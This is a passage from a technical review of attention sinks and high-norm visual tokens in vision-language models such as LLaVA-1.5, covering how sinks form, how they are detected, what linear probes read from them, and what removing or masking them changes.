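The approximation also implies that encoder sinks should leave the projector as similar vectors for every image, because the same column dominates each time. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they averaged the encoder sinks of each image and compared the averages across 1,000 images, the cosine similarity was above 0.99. Neither this result nor the similar alignment that Wang and colleagues measured in DINOv2 rules out that the tokens carry information about the image, which probing can test.

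A token with a uniformly high norm has a low sink-dimension ratio, so the detector would not mark an encoder sink as it enters the decoder. In the decoder's second-to-last layer, however, Luo and colleagues found that encoder sinks had consistently large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, averaged over 300 examples. None of these is a sink dimension of the original language model. This finding is compatible with the uniform norms that Choi and colleagues saw at the input if the large values develop as the tokens pass through the decoder.

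Encoder sinks and decoder sinks may be less distinct than their different dimensions suggest. In Choi and colleagues' data, 2,744 visual tokens from 300 images exceeded the threshold in dimension 2533 at layer 2, or about nine per image. That is two more than the average number of decoder sinks. Encoder sinks could account for the extra two, which would mean that most of them also acquire the language model's own massive activation. The overlap is clear in LLaVA-OneVision, where both kinds of sink had massive activations in dimension 458 by layer 4.

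### How decoder sinks form

Decoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5 have no unusual norm when they leave CLIP. Their spikes appear within the first few decoder layers. To narrow down the step, Fan and colleagues compared the hidden states of decoder sinks with that of the beginning-of-sequence token after each attention step and each MLP. The similarity began to rise at the first MLP and the second attention step, then jumped after the second MLP, where the hidden states pointed in almost the same direction. The five visual tokens most similar to the beginning-of-sequence token at that point stayed among the most similar in later layers.

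Skipping the second MLP for the decoder sinks prevented the alignment, which is better evidence that the MLP causes it than the timing alone. The residual stream carries the spikes on to later layers.

The alignment is striking because most visual tokens change little in the early layers. Fan and colleagues report that visual tokens enter with much higher norms than text tokens, so early layers add little in comparison. When they shrank the projector's output to a hundredth of its size, the early layers changed the visual tokens much more, and the model performed worse at image understanding. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in nine models whose projectors they trained while keeping the encoders and language models frozen. Visual tokens at the decoder's input were most similar to text tokens from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. If most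 visual tokens arrive in a form that suits the middle layers, they need little change in the early ones. The second MLP has to write a very large value to turn a visual token with such a high norm toward the beginning-of-sequence token in a single step.

An MLP processes each token separately, so something in these tokens must trigger the massive activation. Fan and colleagues found that decoder sinks from different images already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at the decoder's input. In LLaVA-OneVision, Choi and colleagues traced the difference back to the encoder. The tokens that later became decoder sinks had elevated values in SigLIP's dimensions 192 and 833, and they entered the decoder with norms between those of encoder sinks and ordinary tokens. "Ordinary in the encoder" may therefore mean only that a token did not pass the test for encoder sinks. The decoder creates the massive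 activation, but the encoder and projector may largely determine which tokens receive it.

A visual token can look the same in every image without being a sink. Fan and colleagues describe another group, which they call dead tokens, that makes up about 30% of all visual tokens. These are also highly repetitive across images and far from the decoder's word embeddings, but together they receive less than 8% of the attention from text tokens to the image.

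### Comparing keys with the text sink

The tests so far examine hidden states, but attention heads compare queries with keys. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026), Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested whether visual sinks have keys similar to the text sink's key. They compared six possible detectors on ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families.

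The researchers first defined a sink without relying on any of the detectors. They used the V* benchmark, whose questions are about a small object at a known location in a large photograph. A visual token counted as a sink if it lay outside the box around the object and received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention from the question to the image. In seven models, which the researchers call sink-bearing, these tokens received more than 15% of the image attention at the model's peak layer, where their share was largest.

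Their detector is a centred cosine similarity. With $k_j$ as the key of visual token $j$, $k_t$ as the key of the text sink and $\bar{k}$ as the average key of the visual tokens, it is

$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert\, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

Subtracting the average removes whatever all the visual keys have in common. The researchers compute the similarity separately for each set of keys in a layer and average the results.

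Each detector's score is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen other token. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. In most layers of the Gemma-4 models, tokens can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens (a sliding window), so the table lists these models separately. Each figure in the table is the lowest AUC in its group.

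| Detector | Four sink-bearing models with full attention | Three Gemma-4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Centred key similarity | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Key similarity without centring | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| High hidden-state norm | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Low value norm | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Low key norm | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Low variation in attention scores | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that only the centred similarity detects sinks with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model that has them. This conclusion depends heavily on Gemma-4, because hidden-state norm and value norm also reach 0.99 in the other four models. In Pixtral, however, the hidden states with the largest norms did not belong to the sinks. Centring makes a difference only in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

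Even the centred similarity does not pick out individual sinks in Gemma-4. Among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in an image with $k$ sinks, at least 95% were sinks in the four full-attention models, but 61%, 18% and 7% were sinks in the Gemma-4 models. A high AUC hides this because sinks are rare. In an image with 3,000 visual tokens, an AUC of 0.99 still allows about 30 other tokens to rank above a typical sink.

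The comparison also omits the detector that Kang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues tested the hidden-state norm and attributed it to them, but the original detector is a ratio that a high norm alone does not raise. It could perform better or worse on these models than the table suggests. The ten models also included no LLaVA model, so the results do not settle which detector works best on LLaVA models.

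The attention formula gives a key-based detector an advantage, because two keys with similar directions and lengths get similar scores from every query. If the text sink attracts attention from the question, a visual token with nearly the same key will too. The high AUC is still informative, because visual sinks could have attracted attention from the question through a different key direction.

Edits to the keys support the view that the text-sink direction causes sinks to attract attention. On 20 V* images, Zhang and colleagues removed this direction from the sinks' keys in the four full-attention models, and the sinks' share of the image attention fell to zero. In Pixtral, where all visual keys are shifted along this direction, they moved the sinks to the median instead. Removing a random direction had no effect. When they gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, those tokens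 received 91% to 97% of the image attention, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length. The same kind of edit can clean attention maps.

Fan and colleagues' result for LLaVA fits this account. A key is a linear function of the normalised hidden state, so if the second MLP turns a decoder sink's hidden state toward that of the beginning-of-sequence token, their keys should also become similar, apart from the effect of position encoding. Encoder sinks are harder to fit into this account because their largest values in late layers lie in other dimensions.

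The language model seems to have more influence than the encoder on whether strong visual sinks appear. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but sinks held 2% of the image attention in the first, which has a Qwen2.5 decoder, and 24% in the second, which has a Qwen3 decoder. Differences in training might also contribute.

In Gemma-4, visual tokens become sinks for a different reason. In its sliding-window layers, a long image leaves the text sink outside the window that the question tokens can attend to. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, between a third and a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text, so the visual sinks had been replacing the text sink. The visual sinks' value vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate the output of those layers, whereas sinks in the full-attention models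 have short value vectors.

### Does the decoder attend to encoder sinks?

The studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B differ on how much attention the decoder gives to encoder sinks. Luo et al. and Choi et al. both measured high attention to them. Fan et al. write that the decoder "largely disregards" them and that its visual sinks arise from its own dynamics.

| Study | Test for encoder sinks | Attention measured from | Result |
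|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | CLIP norm above 100 | Output tokens, 1,000 image-question pairs | About seven times an ordinary token's share |
| Choi and colleagues | At least 60 in CLIP dimension 650 | Final token of the prompt, 300 questions, layer by layer | Well above ordinary tokens |
| Fan and colleagues | CLIP norm above 75 | No figure in the main text | Largely disregarded |

Part of the disagreement could come from selecting different tokens. Fan and colleagues measure the norm in CLIP's last layer, but LLaVA-1.5 takes its features from the second-to-last layer, where Choi and colleagues look for encoder sinks. Choi and colleagues use a cutoff of 75, following Jiang and colleagues, who used it for a smaller OpenCLIP model. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, that cutoff would add any tokens with norms between 75 and 100, which their own cutoff excludes. If these tokens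 receive ordinary attention, they would lower the group's average attention.

The way each study averages may matter more. Luo and colleagues report that each encoder sink receives an average of 1.13% of the attention, each decoder sink 1.27% and each other visual token 0.1532%. These appear to be shares of the attention to the image, since they add up to almost exactly 100% for 576 tokens that include four encoder sinks and seven decoder sinks. On that assumption, the encoder sinks together receive about 4.5%, the decoder sinks about 9% and the ordinary tokens about 87%. Each encoder sink then receives much more attention than an ordinary token, but the encoder sinks as a group receive very little, especially when attention to the text sink is also counted. Someone who looked at the group's share could reasonably say that the decoder disregards them.

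The choice of which tokens count as ordinary also affects the ratio, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. If the dead tokens received no attention, excluding them would raise the average for the remaining ordinary tokens by about 43%, and an encoder sink would still receive roughly five times that average.

Choi and colleagues' measurements are more useful for studying how the model forms its answer, because they follow the final prompt token through every layer. But they average over heads, which could hide a split between a few heads that attend strongly to encoder sinks and many that ignore them. Choi and colleagues found more attention per token to encoder sinks than to decoder sinks, whereas Luo and colleagues found slightly less. The studies might differ because Choi and colleagues measured attention from the final prompt token and Luo and colleagues from output tokens, or because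 they used different tests for sinks.

In the available measurements, encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive several times as much attention as ordinary visual tokens. Two studies with different selection rules agree on this, and the contrary claim comes without a comparable measurement. On Luo and colleagues' averages, an encoder sink receives about 6.5 times an equal share of attention and a decoder sink about 7.3 times, both far below the factor of 100 that Zhang and colleagues require at a model's peak layer. The share of image attention needed to meet that threshold depends on the number of visual tokens. It is 3% when Qwen3-VL divides a V* image into about 3,300 tokens, but 17% when LLaVA-1.5 uses 576.

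## Probing: what information sink tokens carry

Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on a sink token, but they don't show what the token contains. To find out, researchers usually train a linear probe on the token's hidden state. If $x$ is the hidden state and the task is to choose one of several classes, the probe computes a score for each class $c$ and picks the highest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot x + b_c)$$

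Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w_c$ and constants $b_c$, while the model stays frozen. A probe this simple can compute very little, so if it can identify the aircraft in new photographs, the hidden state must already contain information that distinguishes one aircraft from another. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

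### Position and pixels

Darcet and colleagues used probes to test how much information a high-norm patch retains about its own part of the image. In ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, they trained one linear probe to predict a patch's position in the grid and another to reconstruct its pixels. They then compared the results for ordinary patches and patches with output norms above 150.

| Patch | Correct position (%) | Average distance from true position | Pixel error |
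|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.7 | 0.79 | 18.38 |
| High-norm | 22.8 | 5.09 | 25.23 |

Position embeddings initially give every patch token information about its position. When a probe predicts a token's position incorrectly, its guess is off by an average of about 1.4 patches for an ordinary token and 6.6 for a high-norm token, if the distances are in patches. The probe's wrong guesses therefore tend to be close neighbours for ordinary patches, but are often in a different part of the image for high-norm patches.

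High-norm tokens retain some local information. The probe identifies their position on a 16 by 16 grid 22.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. High-norm tokens are more common at some positions than others, but this could help the probe only a little. If 20% of the tokens at the most common position were high-norm, compared with 2.37% overall, always guessing that position for a high-norm token would be right only about 3% of the time.

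The probes may also underestimate how much information high-norm tokens retain. Darcet and colleagues appear to have trained each probe on all patches together, so it would mostly have learned how ordinary tokens encode position and pixels. If high-norm tokens encode the same information differently, the probe would miss it. However, the neuron edits by Jiang and colleagues suggest that much of the information is lost, since moving high-norm tokens onto a misleading word in an image stopped the word from misleading CLIP.

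### The class of the image

To test whether individual tokens carry information about the whole image, Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either ordinary or high-norm, and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. Classifiers trained on high-norm tokens were more accurate on all 14 datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of them.

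| Dataset | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Objects (Caltech 101) | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Places (Places205) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

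The gap is largest on datasets whose classes look alike. An ordinary patch showing part of a wing may be enough to recognise an aircraft, but rarely to identify the aircraft model. A high-norm patch usually shows plain background, so its token's information about the aircraft model must have come from other patches through attention.

ImageNet and Places205 are exceptions. There, high-norm tokens are only two or three points better than ordinary ones and far worse than [CLS]. The ImageNet result does not hold for DINOv2 in general, because Jiang and colleagues found a much larger difference in DINOv2 Large:

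| Token given to the probe | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6 | 93.4 | 99.4 |
| High-norm patch | 84.5 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 | 93.0 | 99.1 |
| Trained register | 83.1 | 93.0 | 99.2 |
| Central patch | 73.3 | 88.1 | 98.0 |

The central patch is a demanding comparison because the object in ImageNet photographs is usually near the middle. The high-norm patch still scored 11.2 points higher and almost matched [CLS]. Model size might explain why the high-norm tokens in ViT-g did so much worse on ImageNet. Probe training might also explain it, since ImageNet and Places205 are by far the largest datasets in the first table. CIFAR-10 is too easy to show differences between the tokens, as even the central patch reaches 98.0%.

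The test-time register matched the high-norm patch on ImageNet, although it starts as a vector of zeros and doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The edit gives it the activations of 45 register neurons, which can hardly be enough to distinguish 1,000 classes. Nearly all the information the probe uses must therefore have reached the register through attention in later layers. Moving the high norm to a new token evidently causes that token to collect a summary of the image too.

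### Sinks in CLIP and SigLIP

Vision-language models usually have an encoder trained on captions, such as CLIP or SigLIP. Luo and colleagues probed the sinks in both encoders, before the projector. For each photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, they averaged the hidden states of all the sinks and, separately, those of five randomly chosen other tokens for comparison. Each task had 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

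| What the probe predicts | Guessing | CLIP, other tokens | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, other tokens | SigLIP, sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class, out of ten | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 | 64.7 | 85.0 |
| Brightness, out of four levels | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 72.2 |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Number of objects, from one to four | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 59.9 |

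Probes on the sinks are most accurate for properties of the whole photograph, such as overall brightness. Judging brightness requires information from many patches, because a dark patch might show a black dog in bright sunlight. The sinks contain much less information about where the object is. With 1,000 test examples, a score near 30% has a margin of error of almost three points either way, so CLIP's 1.5-point advantage on the quadrant task could easily be due to chance.

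Sinks therefore seem better suited to a question like "What animal is this?" than to "Is the dog on the left?" But the comparison with five other tokens does not show that only sinks have this information. LLaVA-1.5 passes more than 560 other visual tokens to its decoder, and together they may contain all the same information.

### Following the information through the decoder

The projector and the decoder both change the visual tokens, so information that CLIP stored in a sink could disappear later. Choi and colleagues checked this by training probes at each decoder layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured solids, for which the contents of every scene are known exactly. The probes had four tasks:

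- **Count:** predict the total number of objects.
- **Size:** take the largest object and assign it to one of five size ranges.
- **Colour:** decide which of eight colours appear in the scene.
- **Shape:** decide which of three shapes appear in the scene.

At each layer, Choi and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the encoder sinks and, separately, those of the decoder sinks. As a baseline, they averaged the hidden states of five random tokens that were not sinks at any layer. They used the same five tokens at every layer, so changes between layers could not come from choosing different tokens.

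Both kinds of sink scored higher than the ordinary tokens on all four tasks, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The gap was largest for counting, which depends on the whole scene. For colour and shape, it gradually narrowed in deeper layers as the ordinary tokens improved. The sinks' scores stayed level or rose with depth. Choi and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that language models can quickly lose the identity of individual words in their early layers.

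Information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, which may be why the sink tokens' probing scores stay high in later layers. A high score at layer 30 therefore does not show that layer 30 used the information.

The result for decoder sinks is more surprising, because these tokens seemed ordinary in the encoder and acquire the same massive activations as the text sink. If they only absorbed unused attention, they would not need to contain a description of the scene. Their early advantage suggests that they already contained much of it when they entered the decoder.

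The absolute scores can be misleading, especially for shape. In a scene with six objects of random shapes, any given shape is present about 91% of the time, so a probe that always answered "present" would score well without using the image. This does not affect the comparison between sinks and ordinary tokens, since both groups come from the same scenes, but the number of tokens in each average differs between the groups.

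### Decoding encoder sinks into words

A probe can only find properties that the researcher has chosen in advance. Luo and colleagues also tried a more open-ended method, in which LLaVA-1.5's decoder translated each visual token into words. They ran the visual tokens through all the decoder layers, blocking attention to them so that they could not exchange information. The decoder's output layer, which normally predicts the next word, then gave a set of likely words for each token.

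They did this for 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people. The sinks often produced words for the main object, such as "cat" or "person", while other tokens produced far fewer related words. Because the visual tokens could not exchange information, the information that distinguished the cat photographs from the others must have been in the sink when it entered the decoder. The decoder layers may have made this information more specific, for example by turning a vague representation of a furry animal into the word "cat".

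The comparison with other tokens is less informative, because most patches in a photograph of a cat may show a sofa or a wall, and "sofa" would be a good translation of a sofa patch.

Luo and colleagues also plotted which patches attended to a sink in CLIP's second-to-last layer. Patches across the foreground attended to it in one attention head, and patches across the background did in another. An ordinary token received attention mainly from its neighbours. They take this as evidence that sinks capture broad context, but the attention a token receives shows only where its information goes. Seeing where the information came from would require plotting the sink's own attention to other patches in earlier layers. The probes and decoded words are better evidence of what the sink contains.

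Fan and colleagues obtained very different words from the same model. They used cosine similarity to find the decoder's input word embeddings closest to the visual tokens. This avoids running the tokens through the decoder, whose layers might add meaning. Encoder sinks were closest to the fragment "igh" and decoder sinks to "jav".

These fragments are weak evidence that sinks carry no information. Fan and colleagues applied the lookup to the average of each group of similar tokens, and averaging over many images cancels much of what differs between them. The lookup also misses most ordinary content. At the decoder's input, it retrieved an object's annotated label for only about 2% of the tokens inside that object's bounding box.

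### Nearly identical vectors can carry different information

Fan and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 between the average encoder sinks of different images, which is the stronger argument against the sinks carrying image-specific content. They conclude that the sinks are largely redundant and do not hold a meaningful summary of the image. They also found that the model performed as well without these tokens, though this tests whether the decoder needs them rather than what information they carry.

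As with DINOv2's high-norm tokens, high similarity and successful probing are compatible. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the sinks of two images are

$$x = s + a, \qquad y = s + b$$

where $s$ is a shared component of length 100, and $a$ and $b$ are image-specific components of length 10. If all three are perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{s \cdot s}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 0.990$$

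The vectors are still about 14 apart, and a linear probe with weights $w = a - b$ can separate them perfectly by the sign of its score. The shared component is perpendicular to both $a$ and $b$, so it adds nothing to the score, which is 100 for $x$ and −100 for $y$.

A large shared component would also explain the lookup results. It would dominate the cosine similarity with every word embedding, so the closest word fragment would be the same for a cat as for an aircraft. Subtracting the average sink over many images from each sink before comparing them would remove most of this component and show how much the rest differs. Zhang and colleagues similarly subtracted the average visual key before comparing keys.

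The illustration shows only that sinks could carry image-specific content, but the probes provide evidence that they do. A probe identified the object class from CLIP's sinks 86.5% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. It could not have done so if the sinks were the same for every image. The CLEVR probes also found image-specific information in LLaVA-1.5-7B's sinks after the projector. Fan and colleagues are right that encoder sinks are extremely similar, but this similarity does not support their conclusion that the tokens lack image-specific meaning.

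### High norms without a summary of the image

In DINOv2, the tokens with high norms also summarise the image, but *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two properties can occur separately, so one is not a reliable sign of the other. A diffusion transformer generates an image by removing noise in steps, and a pixel-space model does this directly on the pixels instead of on a compressed version of the image.

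Without registers, these models had no high-norm patch tokens. When Starodubcev and colleagues added registers, some of them developed high norms. The researchers suggest that patches cannot take on high norms because every patch has to help predict the output, whereas registers can because the training objective does not apply to them directly.

They then trained linear probes to predict the image's class from individual registers after the fifth of 12 layers. Some registers reached about 90% accuracy, others about 40%, and some only about 2%. The registers with the highest norms scored lowest. Their attention maps also had no recognisable pattern, while some of the other registers attended to a bird, its beak or the surrounding jungle.

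If the generator received the class label as an input during these tests, part of the 90% could reflect the label instead of the picture. That would not explain why the high-norm registers scored so poorly, since they were in the same model. Many registers without high norms also held little information about the class when the registers were present from the first layer instead of being added after the fourth.

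The best-performing small model had 32 registers, so different registers could specialise. A DINOv2 image typically has only a few high-norm patches, and these may have to serve both purposes. Whatever the reason for the difference, a high norm alone does not show that a token summarises the image, so this has to be tested for each kind of model.

### Readable information need not be used

A successful probe shows that information is available to the probe, which learns its own weights from labelled examples. The model may have no weights that extract the same information. In the illustration above, suppose an attention head's value matrix maps both $a$ and $b$ to zero. The sinks of the two images then contribute the same vector to the head's output, although a probe can tell the sinks apart without error.

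Being able to read information from a trained register does not show that the model uses it. Jiang and colleagues could read the ImageNet class from a register in DINOv2 Large with 83.1% accuracy. But when Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers in the Small and Base models with those from other images, the models classified images about equally well, even though a probe could presumably have read the wrong class from the replacements.

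Choi and colleagues make the same point about LLaVA-1.5. Suppose a user asks how many objects are on a table, and a probe can read the correct number from a sink. The decoder might use that number, or it might compute the answer from the ordinary visual tokens instead. The probe would score the same in both cases. To find out which happens, researchers have to change the sink, or block access to it, and see whether the answer changes.

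## Removing sink tokens: what the decoder loses

Several studies have tested whether the decoder needs its sinks by removing them, or by stopping text tokens from attending to them, and asking the model the same questions again. LLaVA-1.5 usually answers almost as well as before. How much we can conclude about sinks from this depends on how they were removed and how sensitive the questions are to losing a few tokens.

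### Three ways to remove a token

All three methods act after the encoder has finished, so anything the encoder copied from a sink into other patch tokens stays available.

| Method | What stays | What the decoder loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the token with an average | A token at the same position | The original content and the unusual norm |
| Mask attention from text tokens | The token, which later visual tokens can still attend to | The direct route from the token to the text |
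| Delete the token from the input | Only the other tokens | The token at every layer |

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used the first method in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replacing chosen visual tokens with the average of all visual tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used an average instead of a vector of zeros because visual tokens typically have much higher norms than text tokens, so an average should be closer to the decoder's usual input. The match is imperfect because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a vector with a lower norm than a typical visual token.

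This test is also harsher than the one Parodi and colleagues ran on registers. They replaced registers with the average register, which keeps whatever all registers have in common. Replacing a sink with the average of all visual tokens removes both what it shares with other sinks and what is specific to the image.

A token that has been replaced with an average can pick up information again, because it still attends to earlier tokens in every layer. Neo and colleagues translated the hidden states for a photograph of apples into words and found numbers, possibly the count of apples, at background positions. When they replaced such tokens with an average at the input, the numbers still appeared at those positions in later layers.

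Masking sets the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity, so the weight becomes zero and the other weights grow until they sum to one again. Suppose a text token gives a sink the weight $\alpha_s$ and the sink has the value $v_s$. If $u$ is the weighted average of all the other values, the head's output changes from $\alpha_s v_s + (1-\alpha_s)u$ to $u$, a difference of

$$\alpha_s\,(u - v_s)$$

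Masking a sink changes the output even if the sink's value is zero, because the other tokens then contribute more. Their contributions grow by about 5% if the sink had 5% of the attention, and fivefold if it had 80%. Visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5 are usually closer to 5%, which is one reason to expect mild effects.

Deletion is the most thorough method, but it requires knowing in advance which tokens will become sinks. It also moves every later token to an earlier position in the sequence, unless the researcher keeps the original position numbers.

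### Averaging out high-norm tokens

Neo and colleagues wanted to know whether LLaVA-1.5 identifies an object from the tokens at the object's location or from high-norm tokens that summarise the whole image. They chose COCO photographs in which the target object was the only one of its kind and covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. They kept a photograph only if the model recognised the object when it was visible but not when noise covered it.

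Neo and colleagues replaced high-norm tokens, defined as those with norms more than two standard deviations from the mean. For comparison, they also replaced random tokens and the tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most important for the answer. The model had to mention an object in a description, say whether it was in the image, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" They then measured how many correct answers became wrong.

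| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Number | Descriptions (%) | Yes/no answers (%) | Question answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-norm | 3.1 on average | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Object | 12.6 on average | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 on average | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Highest gradient | 5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Highest gradient | 10 | 20.5 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Random | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

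The object tokens matter more as a group, but there are four times as many of them. The rows for five tokens are a fairer comparison, but the test can detect little at this scale. Even the five tokens with the highest gradients changed only 2.6% of descriptions, which is less than the high-norm tokens did. The yes/no question is especially insensitive. Replacing 250 random tokens, over 40% of the image, changed no answers.

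The sample also seems to be small. Neo and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,318 photographs, but the percentages for descriptions and yes/no answers in the first five rows are all multiples of 1/39. If the results come from 39 photographs, 5.1% is two descriptions. The yes/no results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are consistent with a sample of 488. Replacing the high-norm tokens changed none of that model's yes/no answers either, but it changed 7.6% of its descriptions, compared with 3.7% for five random tokens and 17.1% for the five with the highest gradients. High-norm tokens may therefore contribute a little to descriptions.

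In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the design with a larger sample and better-matched controls. They tested both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL3.5-8B on 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. The models had to list the objects in the image and, separately, draw a box around one of them. The table gives the success rates in percent. High-norm tokens made up about 1% of LLaVA's visual tokens and 4% of InternVL's, and the random and gradient rows use the same shares.

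| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating | InternVL3.5-8B, naming | InternVL3.5-8B, locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| High-norm | 59.5 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 |
| Random | 58.0 | 35.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Highest gradient | 52.7 | 31.5 | 77.5 | 43.6 |
| Object | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |

This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment provided. Losing about six well-chosen tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's naming score by 5.4 points, so the test can detect the loss of a few important tokens, and the high-norm tokens are evidently not among them. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, replacing the high-norm tokens lowered both scores by less than half a point.

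Both studies selected tokens by their norm at the decoder's input. In LLaVA-1.5, this criterion selects encoder sinks, which leave the projector with high norms, but misses decoder sinks, which enter the decoder with ordinary norms. Neo and colleagues selected an average of 3.1 tokens per image, close to the 2.6 encoder sinks that Choi and colleagues counted. In InternVL3.5-8B, where sinks receive about a quarter of the attention to the image, the tokens with high norms at the input may not be those that later become sinks.

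### Masking sinks and measuring their contribution

Kang and colleagues tested the tokens that the norm criterion misses. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found the visual tokens with massive activations in the sink dimensions and stopped the text tokens from attending to them. Scores on POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in the image, hardly changed. When they masked the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens instead, the scores fell substantially.

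Text tokens can still receive information from the sinks despite the mask. The massive activations first appear in layer 2, so text tokens can attend to the tokens that will become sinks before the detector marks them. Visual tokens that come after the sinks can also attend to them in every layer and pass on their information.

The drop from random masking is harder to accept, because it involved only about as many tokens per layer as there are sinks, perhaps eight of 576. Neo and colleagues replaced 40 random tokens in LLaVA-1.5 without changing any yes/no answers, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues lost only 1.5 points on naming when they replaced 8% of the visual tokens at random. Kang and colleagues point out that they drew new random tokens at every layer, while the sinks stay largely the same. With eight tokens per layer, roughly 200 different tokens would lose their connection to the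 text in at least one of the 32 layers, but most in only one, so it is not obvious why this would do more damage. They also warn that forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Other studies support the finding that masking sinks does little harm, but not the finding that masking random tokens does more.

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the sinks add to the text tokens' residual stream, using the norm that Kobayashi and colleagues had developed for BERT. Averaged over text tokens, a sink contributed much less than a typical visual token. By Luo and colleagues' averages, a decoder sink in LLaVA-1.5-7B gets about eight times as much attention as an ordinary visual token, so its value vector would have to be less than about an eighth as long to contribute less. *VisiPruner* (2025) measured the value vectors directly and found that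 those of heavily attended visual sinks were much shorter.

The average may somewhat understate how much sinks contribute, because Kang and colleagues' detector also selects tokens that have massive activations but contribute little because they receive little attention. The result also depends on the model. In Gemma-4, visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of some layers, so masking them could have a much larger effect.

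### Deleting both kinds of sink

Fan and colleagues removed encoder and decoder sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B before the first decoder layer, which closes the gap in the masking experiment. They could identify the tokens that would become decoder sinks at the input because these tokens already look alike in every image. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Tokens deleted | Average score |
|---|---|
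| None | 52.7 |
| Decoder sinks | 52.7 |
| Encoder sinks | 52.8 |
| Both | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens, about 30% of the image | 53.7 |
| As many random tokens from the rest | 50.1 |

The individual scores, like their average, changed little when both kinds of sink were removed. Eleven of the 12 benchmarks moved by half a point or less, and scores on POPE and on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, did not change at all. The other benchmark, MME, has a much larger scale and fell from 1,507 to 1,499.

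But the last row of the table shows that LLaVA-1.5 can lose many useful tokens before its average falls much. Deleting about 170 tokens that were neither dead nor sinks lowered the average by 2.6 points. If each of those tokens mattered equally, deleting ten would lower it by about 0.15 points, and an image has only about ten sinks. An average that stays within 0.1 points of the original therefore does not show whether sinks are useless or as useful as ordinary informative tokens. It is still evidence against sinks being the decoder's main source of information about the image.

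The deletion experiment would be hard to repeat on newer models. Fan and colleagues looked for the same groups of near-identical tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL and did not find them at the decoder's input. Strong sinks still form inside Qwen3-VL, so a researcher would have to run the model once to find the sinks and then delete them in a second run.

### Why masking a tenth of the image can do so much damage

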